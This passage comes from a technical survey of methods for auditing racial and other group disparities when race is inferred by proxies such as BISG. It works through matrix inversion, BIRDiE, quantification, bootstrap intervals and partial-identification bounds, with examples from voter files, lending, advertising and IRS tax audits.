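The largest error in the age gap came from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it was right about 89% of the voters it labelled. It labelled only half of the voters, and its labels gave an age gap of 10.3 years, which was 6.0 years too large. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 years of that error to the voters it left out, because it answered "Unknown" disproportionately for older Black voters. When they filled in the missing labels with another classifier, the error in the age gap fell to 0.1 years, but the error in the registration gap grew from 19 to 26 points.

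### Regression audits

Insurers and lenders often test for disparities with a regression, which compares groups after adjusting for factors such as age. If the auditor enters inferred race as a set of categories, each group's coefficient is normally its average difference from a reference group, after any adjustment. Xin and colleagues show that mislabelling turns the coefficient into a mixture:

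expected effect for inferred group j = Σ (share of inferred group j that belongs to group k) × (true effect for group k).

One test of this used about 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race. Each voter was assigned the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. The assigned premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters.

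To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for that person's reported race, then compared the groups that BIFSG had inferred. White voters made up 22% of the inferred Black group, and Black voters made up 11% of the inferred white group. The inferred Black group therefore averaged $2.08 above the true white average and the inferred white group $0.37 above it, so the Black–white gap fell to $1.71.

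When Xin and colleagues used the actual premiums with inferred race, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. Mixing reduced the gap by $0.94, but a link between BIFSG's mistakes and the premiums added $1.71. BIFSG tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, so it is more likely to mistake a white voter for Black in a mostly Black area, and a Black voter for white in a mostly white one. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, these mistakes add high premiums to the inferred Black group and low premiums to the inferred white group.

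A comparison of 100 postal areas supports this explanation. The more an area's racial make-up differed from the statewide average, the more BIFSG's counts exaggerated the difference. The remaining errors were related to premiums after the researchers accounted for local racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment.

The design of the data also made overstatement more likely. Premiums could vary only by postal area, age and sex, so neighbours of the same age and sex had identical premiums whatever their race. This resembles the lending policy where only income matters, which produced the largest overstatement with thresholded labels in the earlier table. Real premiums also depend on driving record and credit, so the balance between the two effects could differ.

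| Group compared with white voters | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race | Reported race, adjusted | Inferred race, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 | $1.08 | $1.14 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 | $1.18 | $1.18 |

Adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment nearly removed the error for Hispanic and Asian voters, but the estimated Black–white gap was still 31% too large. The error in a measured gap can therefore differ by group, even with the same proxy and data set.

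### Keeping the probabilities in the regression

An auditor can also regress outcomes on the group probabilities instead of on labels. Unlike the weighted estimator, this regression measures how outcomes change as the probability of belonging to a group rises. In the lending example where only group matters, approval is 64% where the probability of A is 70%, and 56% where it is 30%. The regression divides the 8-point difference by the 0.4 difference in probability and recovers the true gap of 20 points. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) examines what happens when auditors replace the probabilities with something coarser, such as the most likely group.

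The regression relies on three strong assumptions. First, the group probabilities must be calibrated among people with the same values of the control variables. Second, they must not predict the outcome once the true group and the controls are known. Third, the gap must be the same at every value of the controls. Chen and colleagues' main lending example violates the second assumption because the neighbourhood affects approval directly. In that example, the regression would divide 46 by 0.4 and give an impossible gap of 115 points.

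When the assumptions hold, replacing each person's group probabilities with their most likely group introduces a bias that can differ greatly between groups. Kurbucz shows that an auditor can compute this bias from the probabilities and control variables alone, without knowing anyone's true group. In a simulation with four groups and 8,000 people, Kurbucz examined the comparison that the probabilities informed least. The 95% interval based on the probabilities contained the true value 95% of the time. The interval based on most-likely-group labels was 39% narrower and contained the true value 1% of the time. When the probabilities were rounded to steps of 0.2, the interval contained the true value 91% of the time.

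Kurbucz also compared the two approaches on 464,700 voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using the census surname table as the proxy. The outcome was the number of general elections each person had voted in, and the regression adjusted for voting precinct. The gaps are in standard deviations.

| Group compared with white voters | Reported race | Probabilities | Most likely group |
|---|---|---|---|
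| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The probabilities gave more accurate estimates of the two large gaps, but the labels were more accurate for the small Black–white gap. Surnames suit this method because they had almost no relation to turnout among people of the same race in the same precinct. On the UCI Adult income data, Kurbucz inferred race from characteristics that included occupation, which also affects income directly. For one combination of the racial gaps, the estimate was −0.584 using the probabilities and −0.079 using recorded race.

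## Correcting a gap measured with uncertain group labels

An auditor who knows how the group labels are wrong can often correct the measured gap. But every correction depends on an assumption about the errors, and if that assumption is false, the corrected gap can be further from the truth than the original one.

### Inverting the misclassification matrix

Random errors in the health plan's records put 10% of each group in the other group, which shrank the TPR gap from 20 points to 13.3. The misclassification matrix for these errors is:

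| True group | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 90% |

The recorded groups contain 148 and 52 ill members. If x and y are the true numbers of ill members in A and B, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 148
0.1x + 0.9y = 52.

The solution is x = 160 and y = 40. The auditor then solves the same equations for the ill members whom the model flagged, with 117.6 and 34.4 on the right-hand side, and gets 128 and 24. The TPRs are therefore 80% and 60%, so the gap is again 20 points.

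The correction makes the estimate less precise because solving the equations requires subtracting one noisy count from another and dividing by 0.8, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The standard error of the gap is about 11.1 points, compared with 8.4 for correct labels, and the 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 41.8 points. The auditor would need almost 1.8 times as many positives to recover the lost precision. If 30% of each group had the wrong label, the divisor would be 0.4 and the standard error about 24 points. At 50%, the equations would have no unique solution.

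The method assumes that, among a group's ill members, group labels are wrong equally often for those the model flagged and those it missed. Suppose the records still misplace 16 of A's 160 ill members, but misplace 5% of those flagged and 30% of those missed. This could happen if both the model and the proxy performed poorly for members of A who live in mostly B areas. The uncorrected gap would then be 29.9 points, and the "corrected" gap would be 45 points.

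The auditor can test the assumption by comparing error rates between flagged and missed members in a sample with known labels. If the rates differ, the auditor can recover the true gap by using a separate matrix for flagged and missed members, but then has to estimate four error rates instead of two.

A negative count or a TPR above 100% shows that the correction has failed, but a wrong correction can also give plausible numbers. If the auditor assumed error rates of 20% instead of 10%, the corrected gap would be 47 points, yet the number of flagged ill members in B would become negative only at an assumed rate above about 23%.

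### Drawing a validation sample

The error rates usually come from a validation sample, in which the auditor obtains people's true group labels, typically by asking them. For TPR, the auditor should draw the sample at random from the positives. A simple random sample can contain very few members of the smaller group. If the plan asked 50 of its 200 ill members their group, about ten would belong to B, and one of those ten would have the wrong label. The 95% interval for B's error rate would then run from 2% to 40%.

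The auditor can avoid the assumption about error rates by sampling separately within each combination of recorded group and decision:

| Recorded group and decision | Ill members | Of whom truly in B |
|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 117.6 | 2.4 |
| A, missed | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| B, flagged | 34.4 | 21.6 |
| B, missed | 17.6 | 14.4 |

In each row, the auditor multiplies the number of ill members by the share of sampled people who report belonging to B. Adding up the rows gives 24 flagged and 16 missed members of B, whatever the pattern of errors. The method still requires that people who reply resemble those who do not.

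Suppose the plan can obtain 100 true labels. If it asks all 52 ill members recorded in B and a random 48 of those recorded in A, the standard error of the gap is about 9.5 points. It would be 11.8 points if the plan ignored the recorded groups and used only 100 randomly chosen people. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Gao and Gronsbell describe for missing outcomes, similarly uses predictions for everyone to reduce the variance of an estimate from a small labelled sample.

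*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, by Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), tested how well small validation samples work. They divided the measured gap by an estimate of the factor by which mislabelling had shrunk it, which is another way to invert the matrix. One test used 2,883 English and German players from the football video game FIFA 20. One model predicted whether each player earned more than the median wage, and another inferred nationality from the player's name. The true TPR gap averaged 14 points.

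| Estimate | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|
| Inferred nationality, uncorrected | 8.3 points |
| 100 true labels alone | 8.4 points |
| Inferred nationality, corrected with 100 true labels | 5.4 points |
| Inferred nationality, corrected with 250 true labels | 4.6 points |

The correction suited this case because the wage model used only age and skill rating, which have little to do with a player's name once nationality and wage are known. On the UCI Adult income data, where the assumption clearly failed, the corrected gap was more accurate than the gap estimated from true labels alone, but the uncorrected gap was the most accurate of the three.

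For such cases, Awasthi and colleagues propose collecting group labels for the positives whose group the proxy predicts with the least certainty. On the Adult data, this required far fewer labels than random sampling, but they did not prove that it works in general.

### BIRDiE

McCartan and colleagues designed BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) for auditors who have only names, addresses and outcomes and cannot obtain any true group labels. It uses surname as an *instrument*, a variable that is related to race but has no other connection to the outcome among people in the same area.

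The weighted estimator assumes that Black and white voters named Smith in the same area are equally likely to be registered Democrats. BIRDiE assumes instead that white voters in that area are equally likely to be registered Democrats whether they are named Smith or Thomas. Unlike the weighted estimator, BIRDiE therefore allows race to affect the outcome directly.

Suppose a neighbourhood has equal numbers of loan applicants with two surnames. People with the first surname are 80% A, and the lender approves 66% of them. People with the second are 30% A, and the lender approves 56%. If approval depends on group but not on surname, the approval rates a and b satisfy

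0.8a + 0.2b = 66%
0.3a + 0.7b = 56%.

The solution is 70% for A and 50% for B, a gap of 20 points. The weighted estimator gives a gap of 5 points from the same data.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, so there are many more equations than unknowns, and a least-squares solution can include impossible rates. BIRDiE keeps the rates between 0% and 100% by using an iterative algorithm:

1. Compute each person's BISG probabilities, and choose starting values for the outcome rate of each race in each area.
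2. Update each person's probabilities using their outcome. For example, if 80% of Black voters and 30% of white voters in an area are Democrats, a Democrat who was equally likely to be Black or white now has a 73% probability of being Black.
3. Recalculate the outcome rates using the updated probabilities as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing, then average them over areas according to where each race lives.

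McCartan and colleagues recommend a version that adds partial pooling across areas.

BIRDiE estimated the Black–white gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points for the same one million North Carolina voters used to test the weighted estimator. The true gap was 54.6 points and the weighted estimate was 24.1, so BIRDiE cut the error by 80%. All the methods had fairly small errors for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters. More precise addresses made little difference to BIRDiE's results.

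The data can reveal some violations of BIRDiE's assumption but cannot fully test it. McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups, mostly by national origin, and checked whether these groups predicted party registration after accounting for race and location. Most of the correlations were only about 0.01. Adding the surname groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and by 3.6 at most.

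BIRDiE's assumption fails if the decision-maker discriminates by name. Suppose the lender in the example judged applicants by surname alone, approving 66% of those with one surname and 56% of those with the other, regardless of group. The true gap between groups would then be 5 points, so the weighted estimator would be right and BIRDiE's estimate of 20 points would be wrong. The data would be the same if the assumption held, so the auditor has to find out whether the decision-maker used names.

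Including first names in the proxy may also violate the assumption, because they often reflect parents' social class. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) adapts the approach to lending with a proxy that uses surnames but not addresses, and with racial shares that vary by income.

To estimate TPR, an auditor can treat each combination of decision and outcome as a separate category, estimate how common each category is within each group, and calculate TPR from the results. McCartan and colleagues similarly estimated party registration separately for people who had and had not voted in 2020. But the health plan has only 40 ill members in group B, far too few to expect the accuracy of a test on a million voters.

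McCartan and colleagues also applied BIRDiE to 17.1 million US tax returns, which have no true race labels because the IRS does not record race. They estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black, 4.6% of Hispanic and about 12% of Asian filers. Differences in how many people had mortgages could explain the lower rate for Black filers, but not all of the lower rate for Hispanic filers.

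### Estimating group shares

*Quantification* methods estimate what share of a set of people belongs to each group, without needing to label each person correctly. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, show that these shares are enough to compute fairness metrics. For TPR,

TPR of B = (B's share of flagged positives / B's share of all positives) × overall TPR.

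In the health plan, B makes up 15.8% of the flagged ill members and 20% of all ill members, and the overall TPR is 76%. B's TPR is therefore 60%.

One way to estimate a share is the *adjusted count*:

true share of B = (share labelled B − share of A labelled B) / (share of B labelled B − share of A labelled B).

In the plan's records, 26% of ill members are labeled B, so the true share is (26 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 20%. This calculation is matrix inversion for two groups. Fabris and colleagues correct separately for the people who received each decision, which allows the proxy's error rates to differ between those sets of people.

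A second method, SLD, averages the proxy's probabilities for each person to get a new estimate of the group's share. It then adjusts everyone's probabilities to match that share, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

Both methods assume that the distribution of proxy values within each group is the same in the labelled reference data and in the audited population, even if the groups' shares differ. Shares often differ because some people are less willing to disclose their group. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were less comfortable than white patients on average.

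Fabris and colleagues compared the methods on gaps in selection rate. In one experiment, they took the people who received one of the two decisions and varied a group's share of them from 0% to 100%. In another, they varied the amount of reference data but kept its make-up the same as that of the audited data. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Adult, different shares | Adult, same shares | COMPAS, different shares | COMPAS, same shares |
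|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels (thresholded) | 38.2 | 12.0 | 54.1 | 35.3 |
| Adding probabilities (weighted) | 29.9 | 1.2 | 33.7 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted count | 10.3 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 38.1 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 2.5 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

SLD was the best of these methods when shares differed, but the weighted estimator was better when they matched. The adjusted count was unreliable with little reference data because its error rates were hard to estimate. In another experiment with 1,000 labelled people, it sometimes estimated a gap of 100 points, in either direction, when the true gap was about 30. An auditor should therefore compare the reference data with a random sample of the audited population before choosing a method.

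Quantification can also protect privacy. Fabris and colleagues found two methods that estimated gaps precisely but identified individuals' groups poorly. They left testing the methods on TPR and other error rates to future work.

### When a more accurate proxy gives a worse gap

The most accurate proxy does not necessarily give the best estimate of the gap. Awasthi and colleagues trained several classifiers to infer gender in the Adult data, then used each one to measure the same income model's TPR gap. The true gap was 11.5 points.

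| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate classifier gave the estimate closest to the true gap. Awasthi and colleagues also construct a case in which the most accurate classifier possible gives an estimated gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero. This happens because the classifier infers people's group from the same feature that determines the model's decision.

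Even when errors are unrelated to the decision, the measured gap depends on which members the proxy mislabels. If all 20 mislabelled ill members in the health plan belonged to B but were recorded in A, the measured gap would be 17.8 points instead of 13.3, because everyone recorded in B would belong there. This would be a better estimate of the gap, even though the proxy's overall accuracy would be the same and it would place only half of B's ill members in B. But the estimate would be noisier, because only 20 ill members would be recorded in B.

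Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, when two groups have equal numbers of positives, a given number of random errors shrinks the gap least if all the errors fall on one group. An auditor choosing between proxies should therefore compare the gaps they produce in a validation sample, as well as their accuracy.

### The dual bootstrap

The standard error of 11.1 points for the inverted matrix was calculated as if the 10% error rates were known exactly. If the auditor had estimated A's error rate from 100 people, ten of whom had the wrong label, the 95% interval for that rate would run from 5.5% to 17.4%. As A's error rate rises across that interval, group B's corrected TPR falls from 64% to 46%.

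Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, propose a *dual bootstrap* to include this kind of uncertainty in the interval for a weighted estimate:

1. Resample the data used to train the proxy, and fit the proxy again.
2. Resample the audited data, and compute the gap with the new proxy.
3. Repeat many times, and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

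An ordinary bootstrap resamples only the audited data, so it treats the proxy's probabilities as exact. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 5,000 audited cases, its 95% intervals contained the true gap 67% of the time, compared with 97% for the dual bootstrap. More audited data made the ordinary intervals less reliable because it narrowed them without accounting for errors in the proxy.

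The Census Bureau does not publish the individual survey responses behind BISG's neighbourhood figures, so Lu and colleagues used the bureau's published information on sampling error to simulate plausible racial make-ups for each area. Accounting for sampling error in this way hardly changed the standard errors for most racial groups, because BISG is a simple model based on a very large amount of data. They concluded that BISG's main problem is probably bias rather than variance.

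The dual bootstrap matters more for flexible proxies and small groups. Lu and colleagues trained a random forest to infer race from the health records of 80,000 patients, then estimated rates of asthma, obesity and diabetes in another 20,000. The dual bootstrap made the intervals much wider for American Indian and multiracial patients, in some cases twice as wide, but barely changed them for the larger groups.

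The method assumes that the weighted estimator would be right with unlimited data, so it does not correct bias. In the North Carolina test, a bootstrap interval around the weighted estimate would have excluded the true gap. An auditor who inverts a matrix can also bootstrap, by resampling the validation sample along with the audited data.

### An application to online advertising

Advertising platforms report how many people saw an ad but not who they were, so an outside auditor can't apply a correction to individual viewers. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) adapts matrix inversion to these totals. The auditor builds an audience with equal numbers of people whom BISG labels Black and people whom it labels white, then runs two ads for that audience at the same time, one that the platform might deliver unequally and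 one that is neutral. Running them together controls for who is online and how much other advertisers are paying.

In a sample of North Carolina voters, 47% of the people whom BISG labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. To simplify, suppose the shares are 50% and 15%, and the audience has 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled white. The platform shows one ad to 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of white users, and a second ad to 6.5% of both. On average, 975 people labelled Black and 1,111.5 labelled white see the first ad. The apparent Black share of viewers is 46.7% for the first ad and 50% for the second, a difference of 3.3 points. With correct labels and equal groups, the difference would be 10 points.

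If b and w are the first ad's delivery rates for Black and white users, the auditor can solve

7,500b + 7,500w = 975
2,250b + 12,750w = 1,111.5

to recover 5.2% and 7.8%. This assumes that delivery depends on people's true race and is otherwise unrelated to BISG's mistakes. If the platform favoured certain neighbourhoods, that assumption would fail, because BISG also uses location.

Imana and colleagues tested their correction on simulated ads, using error rates from real voters. With an audience of 10,000, the corrected test detected unequal delivery that the uncorrected test missed when the delivery rate was roughly 8% to 26% below normal for Black users and above normal by the same amount for white users.

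Some of this improvement is misleading, because the significance test treats the corrected counts as if the platform had reported them. In the simplified example, the correction raises the test statistic from 2.1 to 5.8 without any new data. The test leaves out the extra sampling error from inverting the matrix, so it would also wrongly flag too many platforms that deliver ads equally. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for variance in the inference errors. An auditor can use the uncorrected counts to test whether delivery is unequal, because random mislabelling cannot create a difference by itself, and then use the correction to estimate the size of the gap.

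### Matching the correction to the data

The best correction depends mainly on what data the auditor has. McCartan and colleagues recommend checking the result against a small random survey, even when the auditor has millions of records.

| Data available | Method | Main assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates for the group labels | Invert the matrix | Within each group and outcome, errors are unrelated to the decision | Negative counts, or different error rates for flagged and missed people |
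| True labels for a random sample of the audited people | Sample by recorded group and decision | People who reply resemble those who do not | Low response, especially in one row of the sample |
| Names, addresses and outcomes for very many people | BIRDiE | Surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area | Surname groups predict the outcome, or the decision-maker uses names |
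| Labelled data from a population with different group shares | SLD, or an adjusted count if the labelled data are plentiful | Each group looks the same to the proxy in both populations | Estimates change greatly when the auditor resamples the labelled data |
| Every input to an automated decision, with calibrated group probabilities | Weighted estimator for selection rates | People with the same inputs get the same decision | People with identical inputs get different decisions |
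| Only totals by inferred group | Invert the matrix on the totals | The decision is unrelated to the proxy's mistakes within each true group | Impossible rates, or decisions that depend on name or neighbourhood |

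## Bounding a gap when no single estimate is justified

Each of these corrections produces a single estimate by assuming something about the errors in the group labels. An auditor who can't defend any such assumption can still report the range of gaps consistent with the data. Kallus and colleagues proved that such a range exists when only a proxy links decisions to group labels, and showed how to calculate it.

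### The range without assumptions

In the example of the lender with two neighbourhoods, the auditor knows that 70 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood belong to A and 30 to B, and that the lender approved 73 of the 100. If x is the number of approved applicants from A, then x and these totals determine the rest of the table.

| High-income neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
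| Approved | x | 73 − x | 73 |
| Refused | 70 − x | x − 43 | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so x is between 43 and 70. The low-income neighbourhood has 30 applicants from A and 27 approvals, so the number of approved applicants from A there, y, is between 0 and 27. In general, for any area,

max(0, share in A + share approved − 1) ≤ share in A and approved ≤ min(share in A, share approved).

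Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For the high-income neighbourhood they are 0.43 and 0.70, and for the low-income one 0 and 0.27.

Each group has 100 applicants and the lender approved 100 people in total, so the gap in approval rates is 2(x + y) − 100 points. It is −14 points if x and y are as low as possible and +94 if they are as high as possible. The actual values are x = 49 and y = 6, so the true gap is 10 points.

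Kallus and colleagues prove that this range is the tightest possible, because every gap within it fits both data sets. More applicants would not narrow it. The range is 108 points wide, and with 20,000 applicants in the same proportions, sampling error would add only about 1.2 points to each end.

A better proxy would narrow the range. Without neighbourhood data, the gap could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points. If the neighbourhoods were 95% and 5% A, with the same numbers of approvals, the gap would be between 36 and 56 points. A proxy that predicts the decision also helps. If the neighbourhoods were still 70% and 30% A, but the lender approved 98% of applicants in one and 2% in the other, the gap would be between 36 and 44 points.

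For TPR, the auditor doesn't know which group any of the positives belong to, whether the model flagged or missed them. When positives are rare, this can make the range too wide to be useful. Suppose that in every area 2% of the health plan's members are ill, at least 2% belong to A and at least 2% belong to B. All 152 flagged ill members could then belong to A and all 48 missed ones to B, or the other way round, so the TPR gap could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points. Knowing how many ill members belong to each group would narrow this to the range calculated earlier, −30 to 95 points. For a rare outcome, the group make-up of the positives is therefore much more useful than that of the whole population.

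### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They treated race as unknown for 14,903 white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used the full set of such applications to learn how race was related to county and income.

All the ranges for the gap in approval rates contained the true value, but they were wide and all included zero. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely helped. Neither proxy predicted approval well. The data contained no surnames, so the test doesn't show how wide the range would be with BISG.

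The researchers also tried a *smoothness* assumption: that the racial make-up of approved applicants changes only gradually with income, and likewise for refused applicants. The two separate data sets can't confirm this assumption. The researchers used income as the proxy and applied the strictest version of the assumption that the data allowed. They found that white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but the size of any difference was still unclear. The direction of the gap between white applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants was also unclear. A weaker smoothness assumption would have narrowed the range less.

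Their second study, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, had a much stronger proxy. The right dose varies widely between patients. Kallus and colleagues fitted a model that recommended a high or low dose, using data on 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose correct dose was known. They measured TPR as the share of patients needing more than 35 mg a week for whom the model recommended a high dose. The proxies were variants of two genes, the patients' other medicines, or both. The gene variants are related to race and to the dose a patient needs.

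With genes alone, the bounds showed that the model had a lower TPR for Asian patients than for the others. With genes and medicines, they also showed a higher TPR for Black patients than for the rest, at the 95% confidence level. These conclusions required no assumption about how race was related to the model's errors. But even the combined proxy left the direction of the gap between white and Black patients unclear. Auditors of loans or public benefits will rarely have a proxy this informative.

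### Narrower bounds from two covariances

An auditor can often narrow the range by learning how the decision relates to group membership and to the proxy. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed bounds that combine two familiar estimates, the weighted estimate and the slope from a regression of the decision on the inferred probability of group membership.

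Let M be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, let q be the inferred probability of membership, and let Y be the decision. If q is calibrated, then as the data grow,

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, M | q)] / Var(M)

regression slope = true gap + E[Cov(Y, q | M)] / Var(q).

The first covariance is positive if members of the group receive the decision more often than non-members with the same inferred probability. The second is positive if, among people in the same group, those with a higher inferred probability receive the decision more often. When both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope is too high, so the true gap is between them. When both are negative, the slope is the lower bound and the weighted estimate is the upper bound.

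The auditor can check the signs on a subset of people with true group labels:

1. Sort the subset into narrow bins by inferred probability, compute the covariance between group and decision in each bin, and average the results by bin size.
2. Compute the covariance between inferred probability and decision within each group, and average the results by group size.
3. Test whether each average differs from zero.

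*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extended the bounds to error rates. For TPR, the auditor applies both formulas to the positives alone, using probabilities calibrated among the positives.

They tested the method on voter files from six Southern states, with models that predicted who would vote in 2016. For each state they took 150,000 voters, used the true race of only 1,500, and bounded the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR between Black and non-Black voters. Allowing for sampling error, both the new bounds and the assumption-free ones contained the true gap in every case. The new bounds were 3.8 times tighter on average, and up to 5.5 times. They almost always showed the direction of the gap, while the assumption-free bounds consistently ran from −50 to 50 points.

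This comparison favours the new method because the assumption-free bounds do not use the 1,500 true labels. An auditor with that many randomly chosen labels could also estimate the gap directly. If a quarter of the 1,500 voters were Black, the 95% interval for the selection-rate gap would be at most about 12 points wide, whereas a 100-point range made 3.8 times tighter is still about 26 points wide. The covariance bounds are more useful when the labelled people are not a random sample of the audited population. The gap among them may then differ from the overall gap, but the covariances may still have the same signs.

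The new bounds indicate the gap's direction partly because of how they are constructed. With a calibrated probability, the slope equals the weighted estimate multiplied by Var(M)/Var(q), which is at least 1. The two estimates therefore have the same sign, so the range between them cannot include gaps in both directions, apart from sampling error. If the covariances do not share a sign, the auditor may confidently report the wrong direction.

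### When the signs differ

The covariances have different signs in the two-neighbourhood data. The first is −0.021, which is why the weighted estimate of 18.4 points is too high. Within each group, applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, where the inferred probability of belonging to A is 70%, do 50 points better than those in the other neighbourhood, where it is 30%. The second covariance is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.042. With Var(q) = 0.04,

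regression slope = 0.10 + 0.042/0.04 = 1.15.

Both estimates, 18.4 and 115 points, are above the true gap of 10. An auditor would notice that the second is impossible, but estimates that fail to bracket the true gap can also look plausible. Suppose the lender approved 50% of A and 60% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 40% of A and 50% of B in the low-income one. The two estimates would be 2.4 and 15 points in favour of A, although the true gap would be 6 points in favour of B.

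A labelled subset could reveal the problem, and the signs of the covariances would still be useful. In the original example, a negative first covariance means that the true gap is below the weighted estimate of 18.4 points. The assumption-free lower bound is −14, so the gap is between −14 and 18.4 points.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The tax study applied these bounds to audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn and colleagues, whose team included IRS and Treasury staff, analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black using BIFSG with census areas that typically have 600 to 3,000 people.

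| Estimate | Audit rate, Black taxpayers | Audit rate, other taxpayers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 points | 2.9 |
| Regression slope | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 points | 4.7 |

The IRS audited 0.54% of taxpayers overall, so a gap of about one percentage point means it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Results were similar for four other years between 2010 and 2018.

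They remark that the bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not determine even the direction of this gap. This is partly because tax audits are rare. About 12% of taxpayers were Black, so the gap would have been about 4.4 points if the IRS had audited only Black taxpayers, and −0.6 points if it had audited only other taxpayers. Names and addresses narrow this range very little wherever the people who share a name and neighbourhood include enough members of each group to account for all the audits among them.

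#### Testing the assumptions

The researchers had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and the rules for claiming children may expose unmarried people to more audits, so Black taxpayers could have a higher audit rate than others with the same inferred probability. Some research also links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, and audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range. Among Black taxpayers, those with a higher inferred probability might therefore face more audits.

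To test this, Treasury staff matched tax records with North Carolina voter files. They found a unique match for 47% of records, about 2.5 million, and used about 1.6 million in the test. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant, with and without reweighting the sample to resemble the national population. The gap based on self-reported race was 0.84 points before reweighting and 1.28 after, both within the national bounds. Results for the covariances were similar in matches with 2023 voter files from six other states.

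This strongly supports the assumptions, but the evidence comes from registered voters whom the researchers could match by name and address. Taxpayers without a match might differ in ways that reweighting doesn't capture.

The assumptions were less secure for some subgroups. Many low- and middle-income workers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which can give them a payment even if they owe no tax. Among taxpayers who did not claim it, the second covariance was close to zero, and the slope estimate of the national gap was 0.18 points. The gap in the matched sample was 0.20 points, or 0.27 after reweighting, so the slope may be too low to serve as an upper bound for this group. The same problem may affect high-income taxpayers and married couples who claim the credit jointly. An auditor who reports bounds for a subgroup should check the signs of the covariances within that subgroup.

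The width of the bounds also depended on the proxy: they ran from 0.70 to 1.74 points with location alone, about twice as wide as with names included. Ordinary sampling error was tiny because the data covered almost every return. When the dual bootstrap was used to include uncertainty in the BIFSG probabilities, the 95% intervals were 0.73 to 0.91 points for the weighted estimate and 1.17 to 1.46 for the slope.

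#### What the random audits added

Most of the gap arose among EITC claimants. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. In the study's main breakdown, this difference in audit rates accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap, and Black taxpayers' greater use of the credit accounted for another 20% to 21%. In other breakdowns, the share due to the difference in audit rates ranged from 32% to 83%.

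A difference in audit rates does not show whether Black claimants underreported more tax, and ordinary audits alone can't either, because the IRS discovers underreporting only on the returns it selects. Elzayn and colleagues therefore also used 71,878 IRS research audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. They used these to estimate how underreporting was distributed among all Black and non-Black claimants, then combined the result with the ordinary audits. At every level of underreporting, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants.

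They also used the random audits to simulate other rules for selecting 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate for this group. Two of the rules rank claimants by facts the IRS would learn only after an audit, so they serve as benchmarks.

| Rule for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
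| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

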